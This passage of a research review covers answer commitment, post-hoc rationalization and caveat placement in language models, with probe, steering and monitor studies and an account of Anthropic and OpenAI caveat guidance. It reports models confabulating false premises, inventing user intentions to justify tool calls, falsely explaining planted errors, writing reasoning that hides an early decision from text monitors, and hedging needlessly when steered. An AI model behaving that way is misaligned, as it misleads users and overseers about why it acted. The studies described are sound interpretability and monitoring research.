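The researchers also had GPT-5 make small edits to the reasoning so that it implied the opposite answer without stating it. The models switched answers in 52% to 78% of cases on anachronisms. Reasoning had barely improved accuracy on this task on average, yet misleading reasoning changed more answers than on any other task. On social judgments, which were just as predictable, only 10% to 38% of answers changed.

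An early answer is therefore not always binding, and "pre-committed" is too strong a word for some of these cases. A model can start with a strong leaning and still reach a different conclusion based on the text in its context. In an answer-first reply, the model would already have written its original answer by then, so the change could appear only as a correction.

### Steering a model to the opposite answer

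To test whether the direction affects the answer, the researchers steered the models, adding a multiple of w to the activations at every token t after the prompt:

x̃ₜ = xₜ + αw

Positive values of α push the answer towards yes and negative values push it towards no. The researchers tried strengths from 2 to 20 on questions that the models had answered correctly, so whenever an answer flipped, it became wrong.

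Any large disturbance could make a model answer at random, which would change about half its answers on questions with two options. As a control, the researchers steered with the same strength in random directions at right angles to w. Steering along w changed more answers in every model and task. The gap was widest for the two largest models, because random directions affected them less. The direction w therefore influences the answer beyond the effect of a general disturbance.

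In some replies, steered models changed their reasoning to support the new answer. On a sports question about the footballer Lionel Messi, a model without steering stated a true premise and answered correctly. When steered towards yes, it wrote that "Lionel Messi is a basketball player" and answered incorrectly. Cox and colleagues call it confabulation when a model uses a false premise to support its conclusion.

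In another failure, called non-entailment, the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One steered model correctly deduced that a sports car was older than a jeep and a wagon, then accepted the statement that the sports car was the newest.

Most of the wrong answers came with incoherent reasoning rather than a persuasive defence, and incoherence became more common as the steering grew stronger. The researchers used GPT-5-mini to classify the steered replies, then rechecked a random 200 of them. The classifier gave the same label both times in 81.5% of cases. The original labels in that sample were 47 confabulations, 40 non-entailments, 5 cases of sound reasoning and 108 replies with both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow. The confabulations are the best evidence for post-hoc rationalization, since general damage would not be expected to produce falsehoods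 that fit the new answer.

Steering also continued while the model wrote its final answer, so in the non-entailment cases it may simply have pushed the model towards the word "yes" at the end, regardless of its reasoning. Cox and colleagues suggest stopping the steering before the final answer to separate these effects, but they did not run that test.

### Early decisions in reasoning models

The evidence from reasoning models is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-OSS-20B and found that the probe was less accurate on every task except anachronisms, where it still scored above 0.9. Steering had almost no more effect than steering in random directions. They suggest that a reasoning model's answer depends more on what it writes.

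Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found stronger signs of early decisions in two other reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. The models had to decide whether to call a tool, such as a weather service, or reply without one. Before the models began reasoning, probes predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.9 on both sets of requests. These early predictions matched the decision at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

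At the strongest setting, steering changed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the requests and the direction of the steering. Steering of similar strength along an unrelated true-or-false direction changed none. In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but its only tool set the volume. Without steering, the model explained that it could not play the song. With steering, it reasoned that the user wanted the song and the tool was for volume, and concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

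*Why2Speak* (2026) reports a case where the decision formed later. A model had to decide whether to intervene. With reasoning off, a probe could read its decision from the prompt with an AUROC of 0.997. With reasoning on, the probe did little better than a text-based classifier until near the end of the reasoning, when its AUROC rose to 0.976. When the decision forms therefore depends partly on whether reasoning is on, so a finding about a model that answers directly may not hold when the same model reasons first.

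### Explanations that favour the first answer

Steering is artificial, because ordinary users do not alter a model's activations. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) looked for a similar effect without steering. They measured the probability a model gave each option in a multiple-choice question before it reasoned, and treated a more concentrated distribution as a stronger belief. They then compared belief strength with the reasoning that followed.

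When Mistral-7B had a stronger initial belief about a common-sense question, it wrote shorter reasoning that was more likely to support its first choice. The reasoning focused on explaining that choice and gave fewer reasons for rejecting the others. Some of this may be harmless, since an easy question needs less argument, but the model also tended to keep wrong answers it was confident in. Strong initial beliefs could therefore lead the model to omit caveats, since many specific caveats would come from the reasons against an answer.

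Strong beliefs also made models less responsive to another model's reasoning. Wan and colleagues gave Mistral-7B and OLMo2-7B each other's reasoning on questions where it contradicted the recipient's first choice. The recipients adopted the other model's conclusion 38% to 51% of the time when their initial belief was strong, and 57% to 83% of the time when it was weak.

Other tests have found confirmation bias in how models look for evidence and respond to it. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to find a hidden rule by proposing sets of three numbers. The models often proposed sets that fitted their current guess instead of sets that might disprove it. Instructions designed to counter this bias raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. *DERELAB* (2026) tested how models revise beliefs that conflict with new evidence, and found statistically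 significant bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning.

Some explanations are post-hoc by design. Developers who have questions and good answers, but no reasoning to connect them, sometimes have a model write the reasoning backward from the answer and then train other models on it. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measured how much such reasoning depends on the answer. For each token, they compared the model's uncertainty about what comes next with and without the answer in view:

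dependence = average over tokens of [H(next token | Q, text so far) − H(next token | Q, A, text so far)]

Here Q is the question, A is the answer, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. If the answer makes each next word much easier to predict, it is guiding the text.

Telling the model not to reveal the answer until the end slightly increased this dependence, from 47.5 to 52.5 on a scale that the researchers calibrated with reference texts. This happened even though the reasoning shared slightly fewer distinctive words with the answer. Having the model first write an abstract outline, with steps such as "calculate the ratio" but no results, lowered the score to 33.3. A text can therefore state its conclusion last and still depend on it from the start, so the order of the text is not reliable evidence of whether the model reached its answer before or after the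 reasoning.

### Whether a late caveat is a real check

If a model fits its explanation to its answer, a caveat at the end could come from a genuine evaluation of the answer that the one-sided explanation did not suppress. Or it could be part of the fitted explanation, such as a minor reservation that makes the answer look carefully considered.

Models do evaluate their answers after writing them. In Gemma 3 27B, Kumaran and colleagues found a representation of confidence at the line break right after the answer, before any request for a rating. Changing the activations there raised or lowered the confidence the model later stated, while changing them just before the answer did not. When they transplanted the line-break activations from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer had not changed.

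A follow-up study, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), tested whether the same signal helps the model find mistakes. Gemma answered trivia questions and then judged whether each answer was correct. Among its wrong answers, the answer's token probabilities predicted which errors it would catch no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while its stated confidence predicted this fairly well (0.737). This supports the "check afterwards" explanation, because the evaluation contains information the model did not use when it chose the answer.

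When checking its own answers, Gemma approved 98% of the correct ones but also 68% of the wrong ones. It was better at rejecting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied, though some of those were easier to recognize as wrong. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a model had a related bias towards keeping its own earlier answer when that answer was visible. This bias largely disappeared when the prompt attributed the answer to another model.

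Answering first modestly improves confidence scores. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated after they had answered than before, most of all in mathematics. If the scores drew only on an explanation made up to fit the answer, there would be no obvious reason for them to become more accurate.

When a model corrects itself, it can respond to a real error but give a false explanation of how the error arose. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, secretly replaced every "the" in a model's output with an unrelated word while the model was still writing. In all 19 models, the text that followed became less predictable on average, so the change had registered in some form. The models remarked on the odd word in between 1% and 46% of replies, and almost never suggested that a word had been replaced.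 One model, finding "Rowboat" in its answer about the days of the week, apologized and claimed it had meant to write "That's all!", when in fact the experiment had replaced "the" with "Rowboat".

### An experiment that could separate the possibilities

Researchers could test late caveats by steering a model's answer and then letting the model explain it. They would use questions the model normally answers easily, and ask for the answer first and an explanation afterwards, without mentioning caveats. They would steer the model to a wrong answer in one condition and the right answer in another, and stop steering once the answer was complete. They would then count hedges, disclaimers and corrections in the rest of the reply, and check whether each specific caveat identified a real problem.

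| Source of the caveat | After a steered wrong answer | After a steered right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A real check | More caveats, many of which identify the error | Few caveats |
| A fitted story | Caveats that leave the answer standing or excuse it | Caveats that do the same for the right answer |
| Trained style | The model's usual caveats | The model's usual caveats |

Steering might create doubt just by disturbing the network, so the experiment would need to steer along random directions of equal strength as a control. A model also normally reuses its stored activations for earlier tokens, so the altered activations could still influence the explanation after the steering stopped. Running the finished answer through the network again as plain text, without steering, would remove them. Comparing replies with and without this step would show whether the model's internal state suppresses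 caveats or whether seeing the answer in its own reply is enough to suppress them.

No published study appears to have run this experiment, though several have tried parts of it. *Self-Correction Bench* placed identical errors in either the model's own reply or the user's message. It measured the blind spot as

1 − P(correct final answer | error in own reply) / P(correct final answer | error in user's message),

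which averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this by 89.3%, so the models often had the knowledge to correct themselves but did not use it. The study counted final answers, however, not caveats. Planted errors may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When the researchers showed models their own uncorrected errors as if a user had made them, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%.

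Esakkiraja and colleagues came closest, because they changed a decision and then examined the reasoning around it. They had GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 assign each steered response to one of six categories, including one for substantially more hedging or re-evaluation than before. They counted only the cases where both models agreed.

When steering made a model call a tool it would not otherwise have called, none of the 161 responses were classified mainly as hedging. In 108 of them, the model invented facts or user intentions to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged a problem, such as an unsuitable tool, then dismissed it on weak grounds. These acknowledgements had no effect on the decision, though a reader might take them for caveats.

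In 29 of the 88 responses where steering stopped a model from calling a suitable tool, the main change was more hedging or re-evaluation. In one published example, a user wanted a unisex salon in Pleasanton. Without steering, the model searched for one immediately. With steering, it questioned whether the city name needed a state, then told the user that the query was incomplete. The model produced this seemingly responsible request for clarification only because the researchers had steered it away from using the tool.

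These cases show that a model can produce doubts to fit a decision that something else caused, but not how often late caveats arise this way. The judges chose a single category for each response and did not record where the hedging occurred. The steering also continued throughout the reasoning, so it could have altered the doubts directly.

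## Finding doubt early in a reasoning model's text

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its visible reply begins, giving researchers much more text to search for doubt. If hesitation in that text reflects real uncertainty, software could detect it and put a warning at the top of the reply. Models hesitate more when their answers are less settled, but they also hesitate over answers they are about to keep. Most available methods detect whether an answer has settled, not whether it is right.

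### Three ways to follow an answer

Boppana and colleagues followed the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on multiple-choice questions. One set, MMLU-Redux, covers 57 subjects and mostly tests recall. The other, GPQA-Diamond, has 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps of reasoning. The researchers estimated the coming answer at successive points in the reasoning, using three methods:

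- **Attention probes.** An ordinary probe reads the activations at one token, and here it did little better than chance. An attention probe reads the activations at all the tokens so far and learns which ones to weight most heavily.
- **Forced answering.** The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model choose an option immediately.
- **A monitor.** A second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

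The monitor had only the text, while the other two methods could draw on the model's internal state. If they predict the final answer well before the monitor can, the model is writing as if undecided when its answer is already largely predictable. Boppana and colleagues measure this with a performativity rate:

performativity = average of |slope of probe accuracy − slope of monitor accuracy|

Accuracy here means agreement with the model's final answer, right or wrong. Suppose the monitor's accuracy climbs steadily from 40% to 90% over the reasoning, while the probe's climbs from 80% to 90%. The slopes are 0.5 and 0.1, so the rate is their difference, 0.4. If both climb at about the same pace, the rate is close to zero.

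| Model and questions | Probe compared with monitor | Forced answering compared with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, recall | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, hard science | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, recall | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, hard science | 0.227 | 0.185 |

R1's answers to recall questions were predictable almost from the start, much as answers were predictable before any reasoning in the small models that Cox and colleagues studied. On hard questions, the probe and the monitor improved at the same pace, so the answer seems to have formed as R1 wrote. GPT-OSS showed the same difference less clearly, since its rate on hard questions was still about half its rate on easy ones.

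How early the probe works depends on the model's ability as well as the question's difficulty. Boppana and colleagues repeated the recall test with four smaller models trained on R1's outputs. For the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe's accuracy began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. A larger model may simply recall an answer that a smaller one has to work out.

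"Performative" may imply more than the measurements support. The monitor couldn't detect an answer until the text indicated one, and an orderly explanation often goes through the options before naming one. The gap shows that the answer appears late in the text, which is a problem for anyone who relies on the text to find out when a model settled on an answer.

### Whether hesitation reflects doubt

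Boppana and colleagues also used the monitor to find three kinds of hesitation in the reasoning: backtracking, sudden realizations and reconsiderations. They then picked out the R1 responses to recall questions in which the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or above throughout. They found 215 of these among 522 responses.

Hesitation appeared in 2.0% of the steps in the confident responses and 4.5% of the steps in the others. If it were pure habit, it should have been equally common in both groups, so the difference is evidence that written hesitation carries some information about doubt.

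This evidence is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract says that hesitation occurs "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in the probe's prediction, but the rates are 2.0% and 4.5%, a ratio of a little over two to one. Trained style could also explain part of the difference, since difficult questions might both lower the probe's confidence and prompt the hesitant wording that a model learned to use on them.

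A closer link in time would be more convincing, so Boppana and colleagues looked for hesitation within ten steps of a sudden change of at least 20% in the probability of the leading answer. In R1's reasoning on recall questions, reconsiderations were twice as common after such a shift as at other times, but this pattern disappeared on hard questions. In GPT-OSS, hesitation tended to come before the shift, as if writing the doubt had helped to change the answer. The results also varied with the number of steps allowed, so they conclude that hesitation and shifts in the answer have no consistent local relationship.

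Two of R1's responses both read as deliberation, but the probe's prediction changed in only one. When asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The probe was over 90% confident in the same option throughout. When asked what a line of Python would print, the model first settled on the answer for Python 2. At step 38 it considered that the question specified Python 3, and both the answer in the text and the probe's prediction changed.

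### Answers that settle in one sentence

If an answer settles gradually, doubt about it could fade gradually too. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that it more often settles abruptly. They forced an answer after every sentence of reasoning and recorded pᵢ, the model's confidence in its leading answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise:

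i* = the i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Some sentence must always have the largest rise, so it matters how much larger that rise is than the others. In GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was usually close either to its level without reasoning or to its final level.

The researchers kept only problems that the model got wrong without reasoning and for which reasoning raised its confidence in the right answer by at least 0.5. This guarantees a large total rise in confidence, but the rise may be spread over several sentences. It also excludes the easy questions on which Boppana and colleagues found that answers were settled from the start.

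Where the boundary fell depended more on the model than on task difficulty. Gemma 4 26B often settled on an answer after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Before the boundary, models sometimes held one or more other answers with fairly high confidence and then dropped them. After it, they often questioned or rechecked the answer in the text but rarely changed it.

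To test whether this later text mattered, Scalena and colleagues changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition problems. They either cut the reasoning off at the boundary and changed numbers in the part they kept, or kept all of it and changed numbers only after the boundary.

| Share of numbers altered | Answer unchanged, earlier numbers altered | Answer unchanged, later numbers altered |
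|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The earlier text clearly mattered more. The comparison is somewhat biased toward that result, because the model still had an unaltered derivation of the answer when the later numbers were changed, but had nothing else to rely on when the earlier ones were. Altering half the later numbers also changed 28% of the answers, so the model was still using that text, even if the original version would not have changed the answer.

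These findings may be compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues, despite the apparent conflict, because hesitation may reflect genuine doubt without affecting the answer. Similarly, someone can be right to add up a bill a second time even if the total stays the same.

Scalena and colleagues point out that later reasoning might adjust the model's internal confidence even when the answer stays the same. This matters for caveats because the change in confidence could affect whether the visible reply says "8" or "probably 8", but their experiments measured only the answer.

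### The drop in confidence after the answer

A model's confidence just before and just after it writes an answer bears directly on the "check afterwards" explanation. Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026), in *TERMINATOR*, measured it in 3,200 chains of thought on mathematics, science and programming. At each position i they took the 20 most probable next tokens and calculated

Cᵢ = −(1/20) × the sum of log P(token) over those 20 tokens.

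C rises with the model's confidence. When the model is nearly certain of one token, the other 19 have tiny probabilities, and the minus sign turns their large negative logarithms into a high C. When many tokens are plausible, C is lower.

Nagle and colleagues lined up all the chains at the point where the model first derived its eventual answer, then averaged its confidence across them. Confidence rose as the answer approached, peaked as the model wrote it, fell immediately afterwards, and then partly recovered. They connect the fall to words such as "wait" and "but", which often follow the answer.

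The "check afterwards" explanation predicts that doubt will follow the answer, because the network can evaluate an answer only once that answer is in its input. Confidence was highest at the answer, which is where doubt should have appeared if it were simply a readout of the probabilities that produced the answer. The timing also matches the signal that Kumaran and colleagues found in Gemma 3 27B at the line break after an answer.

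Measured confidence might fall at that point even if the model had no doubts. The result of a calculation is easy to predict once the working is on the page, but the text after it could be a check, another method or a conclusion. Training on text in which "wait" often follows a result would have a similar effect. Comparing final answers with intermediate results that are just as predictable would help separate these possibilities.

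The pattern is also an average, and its peak is hard to distinguish from noise in a single chain of thought, so software could not rely on it alone. Individual words are no more dependable. "Alternatively" was more frequent after the answer than before it in 80.4% of chains from one mathematics set, but in only 19.2% of chains from a programming set, where nearly half the chains never used the word.

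Nagle and colleagues found that cutting off the reasoning once the final answer had first appeared did not reduce accuracy. They located that answer in hindsight, so the result doesn't show that doubting an answer is pointless. If a model writes 9, doubts it and changes it to 8, the cutoff comes at the first derivation of 8, after the useful correction. Scalena and colleagues also defined commitment by the model's final answer, which nobody can identify while the reasoning is still under way.

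Later reasoning can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, so doubt that comes after an answer can change it without improving it. Wang and Zhu (2026), in *The Detection–Extraction Gap*, describe 29 mathematics problems on which Qwen3-8B, in thinking mode, first produced the correct answer and then overwrote it.

### What forced answering can miss

Much of the evidence on commitment depends on forcing a model to answer partway through its reasoning, and Wang and Zhu show that this can be misleading early on. They took the first 10% of a chain of thought and either forced an answer or let the model continue freely eight times. For Qwen3-32B in thinking mode, at least six of the eight continuations were right on about 70% of 500 problems, while forced answers were right on only 34%.

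Some of the forced answers look like unfinished work. In one problem, the task is to compute 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … + 99 − 100, which is −50. All eight continuations reached −50, but the forced answer was 50. In another, f(x) = 2ˣ and the task is to find the square root of f(f(f(f(1)))), which is 256. The forced answer was 4, the value of f(f(1)).

Wang and Zhu report that forced answering failed on 42% of the cases in which free continuation succeeded. The true share appears to be higher, because they list 208 such failures, which is 42% of all 500 problems but about 59% of the roughly 350 that free continuation solved.

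A sudden rise in forced-answer confidence could therefore mean that the answer formed in that sentence, or that it had been forming for some time and only then became easy to extract. This ambiguity is less of a problem for *Reasoning Theater*, because its probes inserted no text and gave broadly similar results.

Free continuation has the opposite weakness. The model can work out the answer as it continues, so a correct answer may not support the claim in Wang and Zhu's subtitle that models "know the answer before they can say it". On the mathematics problems, the continuations were about as long as the removed reasoning. Eight attempts from scratch also came within 1.4 percentage points of the accuracy of eight continuations. If a model usually succeeds from an early point in its reasoning, that may show only that the problem is easy for it.

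### Stopping in the text and stopping between layers

The practical aim of much of this work is early exit, which means ending a computation before it would normally finish. In a reasoning model, software can monitor a probe and stop the reasoning once the answer looks settled. Boppana and colleagues report token savings of up to 80% on recall questions and 30% on hard ones, with similar accuracy. In one test with R1, stopping when the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens on recall questions and kept 97% of the original performance. On the hard questions, an 80% threshold saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of the performance.

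Nagle and colleagues' probe shortened reasoning by 14% to 55% on average, depending on the task, and cut Qwen3-8B's waiting time on mathematics problems from 32.7 to 14.1 seconds. It found clear stopping points on easier mathematics and programming problems but not on the hardest questions. Scalena and colleagues' probes fired before the commitment boundary in up to 21% of chains, depending on the model and the task. A system that stopped there would give an answer the model had not yet settled on.

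Early exit also has an older meaning, which concerns a single forward pass. A network with 32 layers normally runs all of them to produce each token. Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, describe the usual rule. After each layer l, the program converts the activations into probabilities for the possible answers and takes the highest as the confidence:

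confidence at layer l = maxₖ pₗ(k | question, context)

It stops at the first layer where this passes a threshold. The text does not get shorter, but each token takes less work.

Early layers can be overconfident in wrong answers. Wynn and colleagues often saw this in the first half of the layers, so they barred exits there. *Beyond Greedy Exits* (2025) reports that at the fourth of BERT-large's 24 layers, about 12% of examples in a two-class test had a probability above 0.7 on the wrong class. BERT-large is an older model that classifies text and does not write it.

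Stopping halfway through the network on every pass also makes longer text incoherent. *One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports that a 24-layer model stayed coherent for a median of about eight tokens when it produced every token from layer 12. Its perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is, rose from 1.70 to 178. Running the full network whenever confidence was low reduced perplexity to 3.2 and took half the computation of running it for every token.

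Intermediate layers sometimes work better than the last one. When Wynn and colleagues gave models examples with wrong labels, some intermediate layers were more accurate than the last layer, which the wrong labels had influenced more. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that intermediate layers can give better-calibrated confidence in multilingual use. An intermediate layer may hold useful information about doubt, but reading it there reveals the doubt only a fraction of a second before the model produces the token. To put a warning before an answer, a system would have to read the signal earlier in the text.

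### Estimating doubt from part of an answer

Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, tested how much of an answer is needed to estimate whether it is wrong. Their method uses logits, the raw scores a network gives possible next tokens before converting those scores into probabilities. It scores each token in the answer based on its largest logits, then averages the few highest token scores. When no new token has entered that top group for a while, the program stops and reports the estimate.

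On CoQA, a dataset of questions about short passages, the method reached an AUROC of 0.791 for Qwen3.5-4B after an average of 16.3 tokens, compared with 0.793 after the full 19.4. On questions about news articles, it reached 0.750 after 11.7 tokens, compared with 0.751 after 15.7. Stopping early lowered the AUROC by at most 0.002, but the program still read about three-quarters or more of the answer on average. By then, a short answer has probably stated its main claim. To put a warning based on the estimate first, a system would have to hold back the answer until the estimate was ready.

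Zhu and colleagues also trained a small model to predict the same score from the wording of the question alone, without the answering model's activations. This version needs no tokens from the answer, so a warning could appear before the answer without delay. It was usually less accurate, with an AUROC of 0.717 on the news questions.

A related problem is deciding, before any reasoning, whether a question needs it. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) tested several methods for this. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond when it always reasoned and 19.2% when it never did. When the choice was based on the model's stated confidence, it skipped reasoning on 54.5% of the questions and scored 29.3%. When the choice was based on a probe of its activations, it skipped reasoning on 6.6% and scored 47.0%. Stated confidence was again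 a poorer guide to the model's limits than its internal state, though Tan and colleagues found the internal methods unstable across models and tasks.

### The cost of a warning that comes first

A system can put a warning before the answer, but with the signals that Zhu and colleagues tested, many warnings would be false alarms. They report balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of wrong answers that a method flags and the share of right answers that it does not flag. On the news questions, this was 0.699 for the estimate from part of the answer and 0.656 for the estimate from the question. The table shows what these figures would mean for 1,000 answers, assuming for illustration that the two shares are equal.

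| Basis of the warning | Answers that are wrong | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Warnings that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the answer | 400 | 280 | 181 | 61% |
| Question only | 400 | 262 | 206 | 56% |
| Part of the answer | 100 | 70 | 271 | 21% |
| Question only | 100 | 66 | 310 | 17% |

As a model becomes more reliable, a larger share of the warnings are attached to correct answers. When only one answer in ten is wrong, about four warnings in five are false alarms, and readers might learn to ignore them. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms but miss more errors. These figures come from small models giving short answers, and better signals could change them considerably.

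A hesitation such as "wait" in the hidden reasoning would be a poor trigger for a warning by itself, because it would flag most confident responses as well as most of the others. At the rates Boppana and colleagues found, and assuming each step is independent, about 64% of confident responses and 90% of the others would contain at least one hesitation in a 50-step chain.

Their probes look more promising because the probes' confidence was well calibrated, but the researchers trained them to predict the model's final answer. If the model has settled firmly on a wrong answer, such a probe would not signal doubt. A warning system needs a probe trained on whether answers are right, like the one Tan and colleagues tested. It could run on the hidden reasoning without changing the model, whereas other approaches train the model to emit a marker of doubt.

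Disagreement between several attempts is another possible trigger. In Wang and Zhu's experiments, only 2.2% of the cases with high agreement among the eight continuations were wrong, so a system that gave no warning in those cases would rarely miss an error. Their method used three to five times as many tokens in total, but running the continuations in parallel would keep the wait short, and the system would have the result before it showed the first word of the reply. False alarms would occur when the answer was right but the continuations disagreed. They would probably be most common on hard problems, where a model can reach the right answer in one attempt and miss it in most of the others.

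## Instructions and incentives that put the caveat last

A company can also tell a model where to put a caveat, without having to detect any doubt. Anthropic has told Claude to end some replies with a warning and to begin others with one. OpenAI's published guidance mostly doesn't specify where caveats should go. Both companies also want the main answer to dominate the reply. Common methods of grading and rating models favour answers over expressions of doubt.

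### Anthropic's dated instructions

A system prompt is text that a model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic's *System Prompts* collects dated versions of the prompts the company uses for Claude on its website and in its mobile apps. In October 2024, Anthropic told Claude to end replies on very obscure topics with a reminder that it may hallucinate. The company told Claude 3.5 Haiku to keep caveats to one sentence, but to begin one-sided arguments with a disclaimer.

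The reminder and the disclaimer both depend on the request, so a model can write either one before it answers. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku detected an unfamiliar name before the first word of its reply. Left-to-right writing therefore did not force the reminder to the end. Anthropic chose to put it there, and in the same month chose to put a different kind of caveat at the start.

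By April 2026, Anthropic was telling Claude Opus 4.7 to disclose caveats briefly and devote most of the reply to the main answer. This rule concerns length, but several others in the prompt set an order. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (September 2026) keeps the rules about order, slightly reworded, and adds one about facts the model cannot verify.

| Prompt | Situation | What Claude should add | Position |
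|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Very obscure topic | A reminder that it may hallucinate | End |
| October 2024 (3.5 Haiku) | One-sided argument | A disclaimer | Start |
| April and September 2026 | Persuasive piece | Opposing views or disputed facts | End |
| April and September 2026 | Factual question about suicide | A note that the topic is sensitive, with an offer of support | End |
| April and September 2026 | Ambiguous request | A question about what the user meant | After an attempt to answer |
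| April and September 2026 | Legal or financial question | A reminder that Claude is not a lawyer or financial advisor | Not specified |
| September 2026 | Fact that Claude cannot verify | A statement that it cannot verify the fact | With the fact |

The September prompt has no closing reminder about hallucination. A notice beside a figure or a name shows the reader which claim to doubt, which a general reminder at the end of a long reply does not. The newer rule is also harder to follow, because the model has to recognize a doubtful fact as it writes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku would probably have broken this rule when it credited Andrej Karpathy with a paper he did not write.

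Refusals follow the reverse order. In one of the September prompt's examples, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog on it. The prompt's sample reply first identifies the character as Sonic and declines to draw him, then offers an original skateboarding axolotl. The programmer Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, reports that he sent Claude the same request and got almost the same sentences back. A prompt therefore appears able to strongly influence the order of a reply when the request matches one of its examples. But this was a single request, and Willison does not report what the model would have written without the example.

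### Instructions that correct a habit

An instruction can be a sign that a model behaved differently without it. *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt* (Breunig, 2026) argues that models and products keep changing and that prompts have to accommodate and govern those changes. For example, the September prompt tells Claude to avoid the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison describes this as a response to a common complaint about Claude's style, so the rule is evidence that Claude used such words often.

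The rule about brief caveats may have a similar origin. Willison lists it among the additions since the prompt for Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic published in June 2026. Opus 4.7 already had nearly the same rule in April, so Anthropic was extending an existing policy to a newer model. It may have done so because it considered Fable 5's caveats too long, or only to make its prompts more alike, but the text of a prompt cannot show which.

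The same reasoning applies to the October 2024 reminder. Anthropic would have had less reason to ask for a warning at the end of replies on obscure topics if Claude had already been putting one there. The reminder may therefore have led Claude to add caveats it used to omit, or to move caveats to the end that it used to put elsewhere.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. It applies more widely than Anthropic's system prompts because it covers models in developers' own products as well as ChatGPT, and OpenAI trains its models to follow it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) asks models to express uncertainty whenever doing so would or should influence what the user does, and more so when the model is less certain or a mistake would be more harmful. By default, models should use ordinary phrases such as "I think", not percentages.

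The guidance lets a model that is uncertain about a significant part of its response add a qualifier near that part or at the end. It does not list the start of the reply as a separate option, though a qualifier could go there if the opening claim was the doubtful one. The passage is also a "guideline", the weakest level of instruction in the document, which the context of a conversation can override.

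OpenAI's sample replies use several orders:

- **Colleges in Rochester.** The approved reply assumes that the user means Rochester, New York, names it at once, lists the colleges, and mentions at the end that the user may have meant another Rochester. OpenAI marks a reply that only asks which city the user means as a violation.
- **A possible bug.** A user in a chat asks for a small addition to some code. The approved reply gives the code first and then points out the possible bug.
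- **A poem with exact line lengths.** The approved reply calls the poem a first pass, and afterwards suggests that the user check the syllables.
- **A company's motives.** The approved reply opens with "There are reports suggesting" and closes by noting that neither company has confirmed anything. A reply that consists only of doubt is a violation.
- **A resignation letter.** A user who has said that stable income is a priority wants to quit the next day. The approved reply raises this conflict before it drafts anything.

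The caution comes first in the resignation example because it might change whether the user wants the letter. In the Rochester and code examples, the answer is still useful even if the caveat matters, and the user can easily ask for a change. That difference would be a sensible reason to vary the order, but OpenAI does not state it as a rule.

The Rochester reply also states which subject it assumes before giving the answer. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* seldom did this. OpenAI's example shows that an answer-first reply can open with the crucial assumption, without a separate warning.

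OpenAI treats a late correction as worse than a correct first answer but better than no correction. When a model is asked for the capital of Australia, the ideal reply gives Canberra immediately. A reply that says Sydney and then corrects it to Canberra has "minor issues", and one that leaves Sydney uncorrected is a violation. A reasoning model can often give the ideal reply by correcting itself in its hidden reasoning before it answers.

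### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations their instructions do not address. The revision organizes the document around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that this value includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about. A caveat anywhere in an answer would fit that definition.

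OpenAI also retired most of its detailed style guidance. According to *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), the style of a reply should now depend more on what users prefer. A fixed position for caveats would conflict with that change. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the old and new versions of the spec and finds them similar in philosophy and practice.

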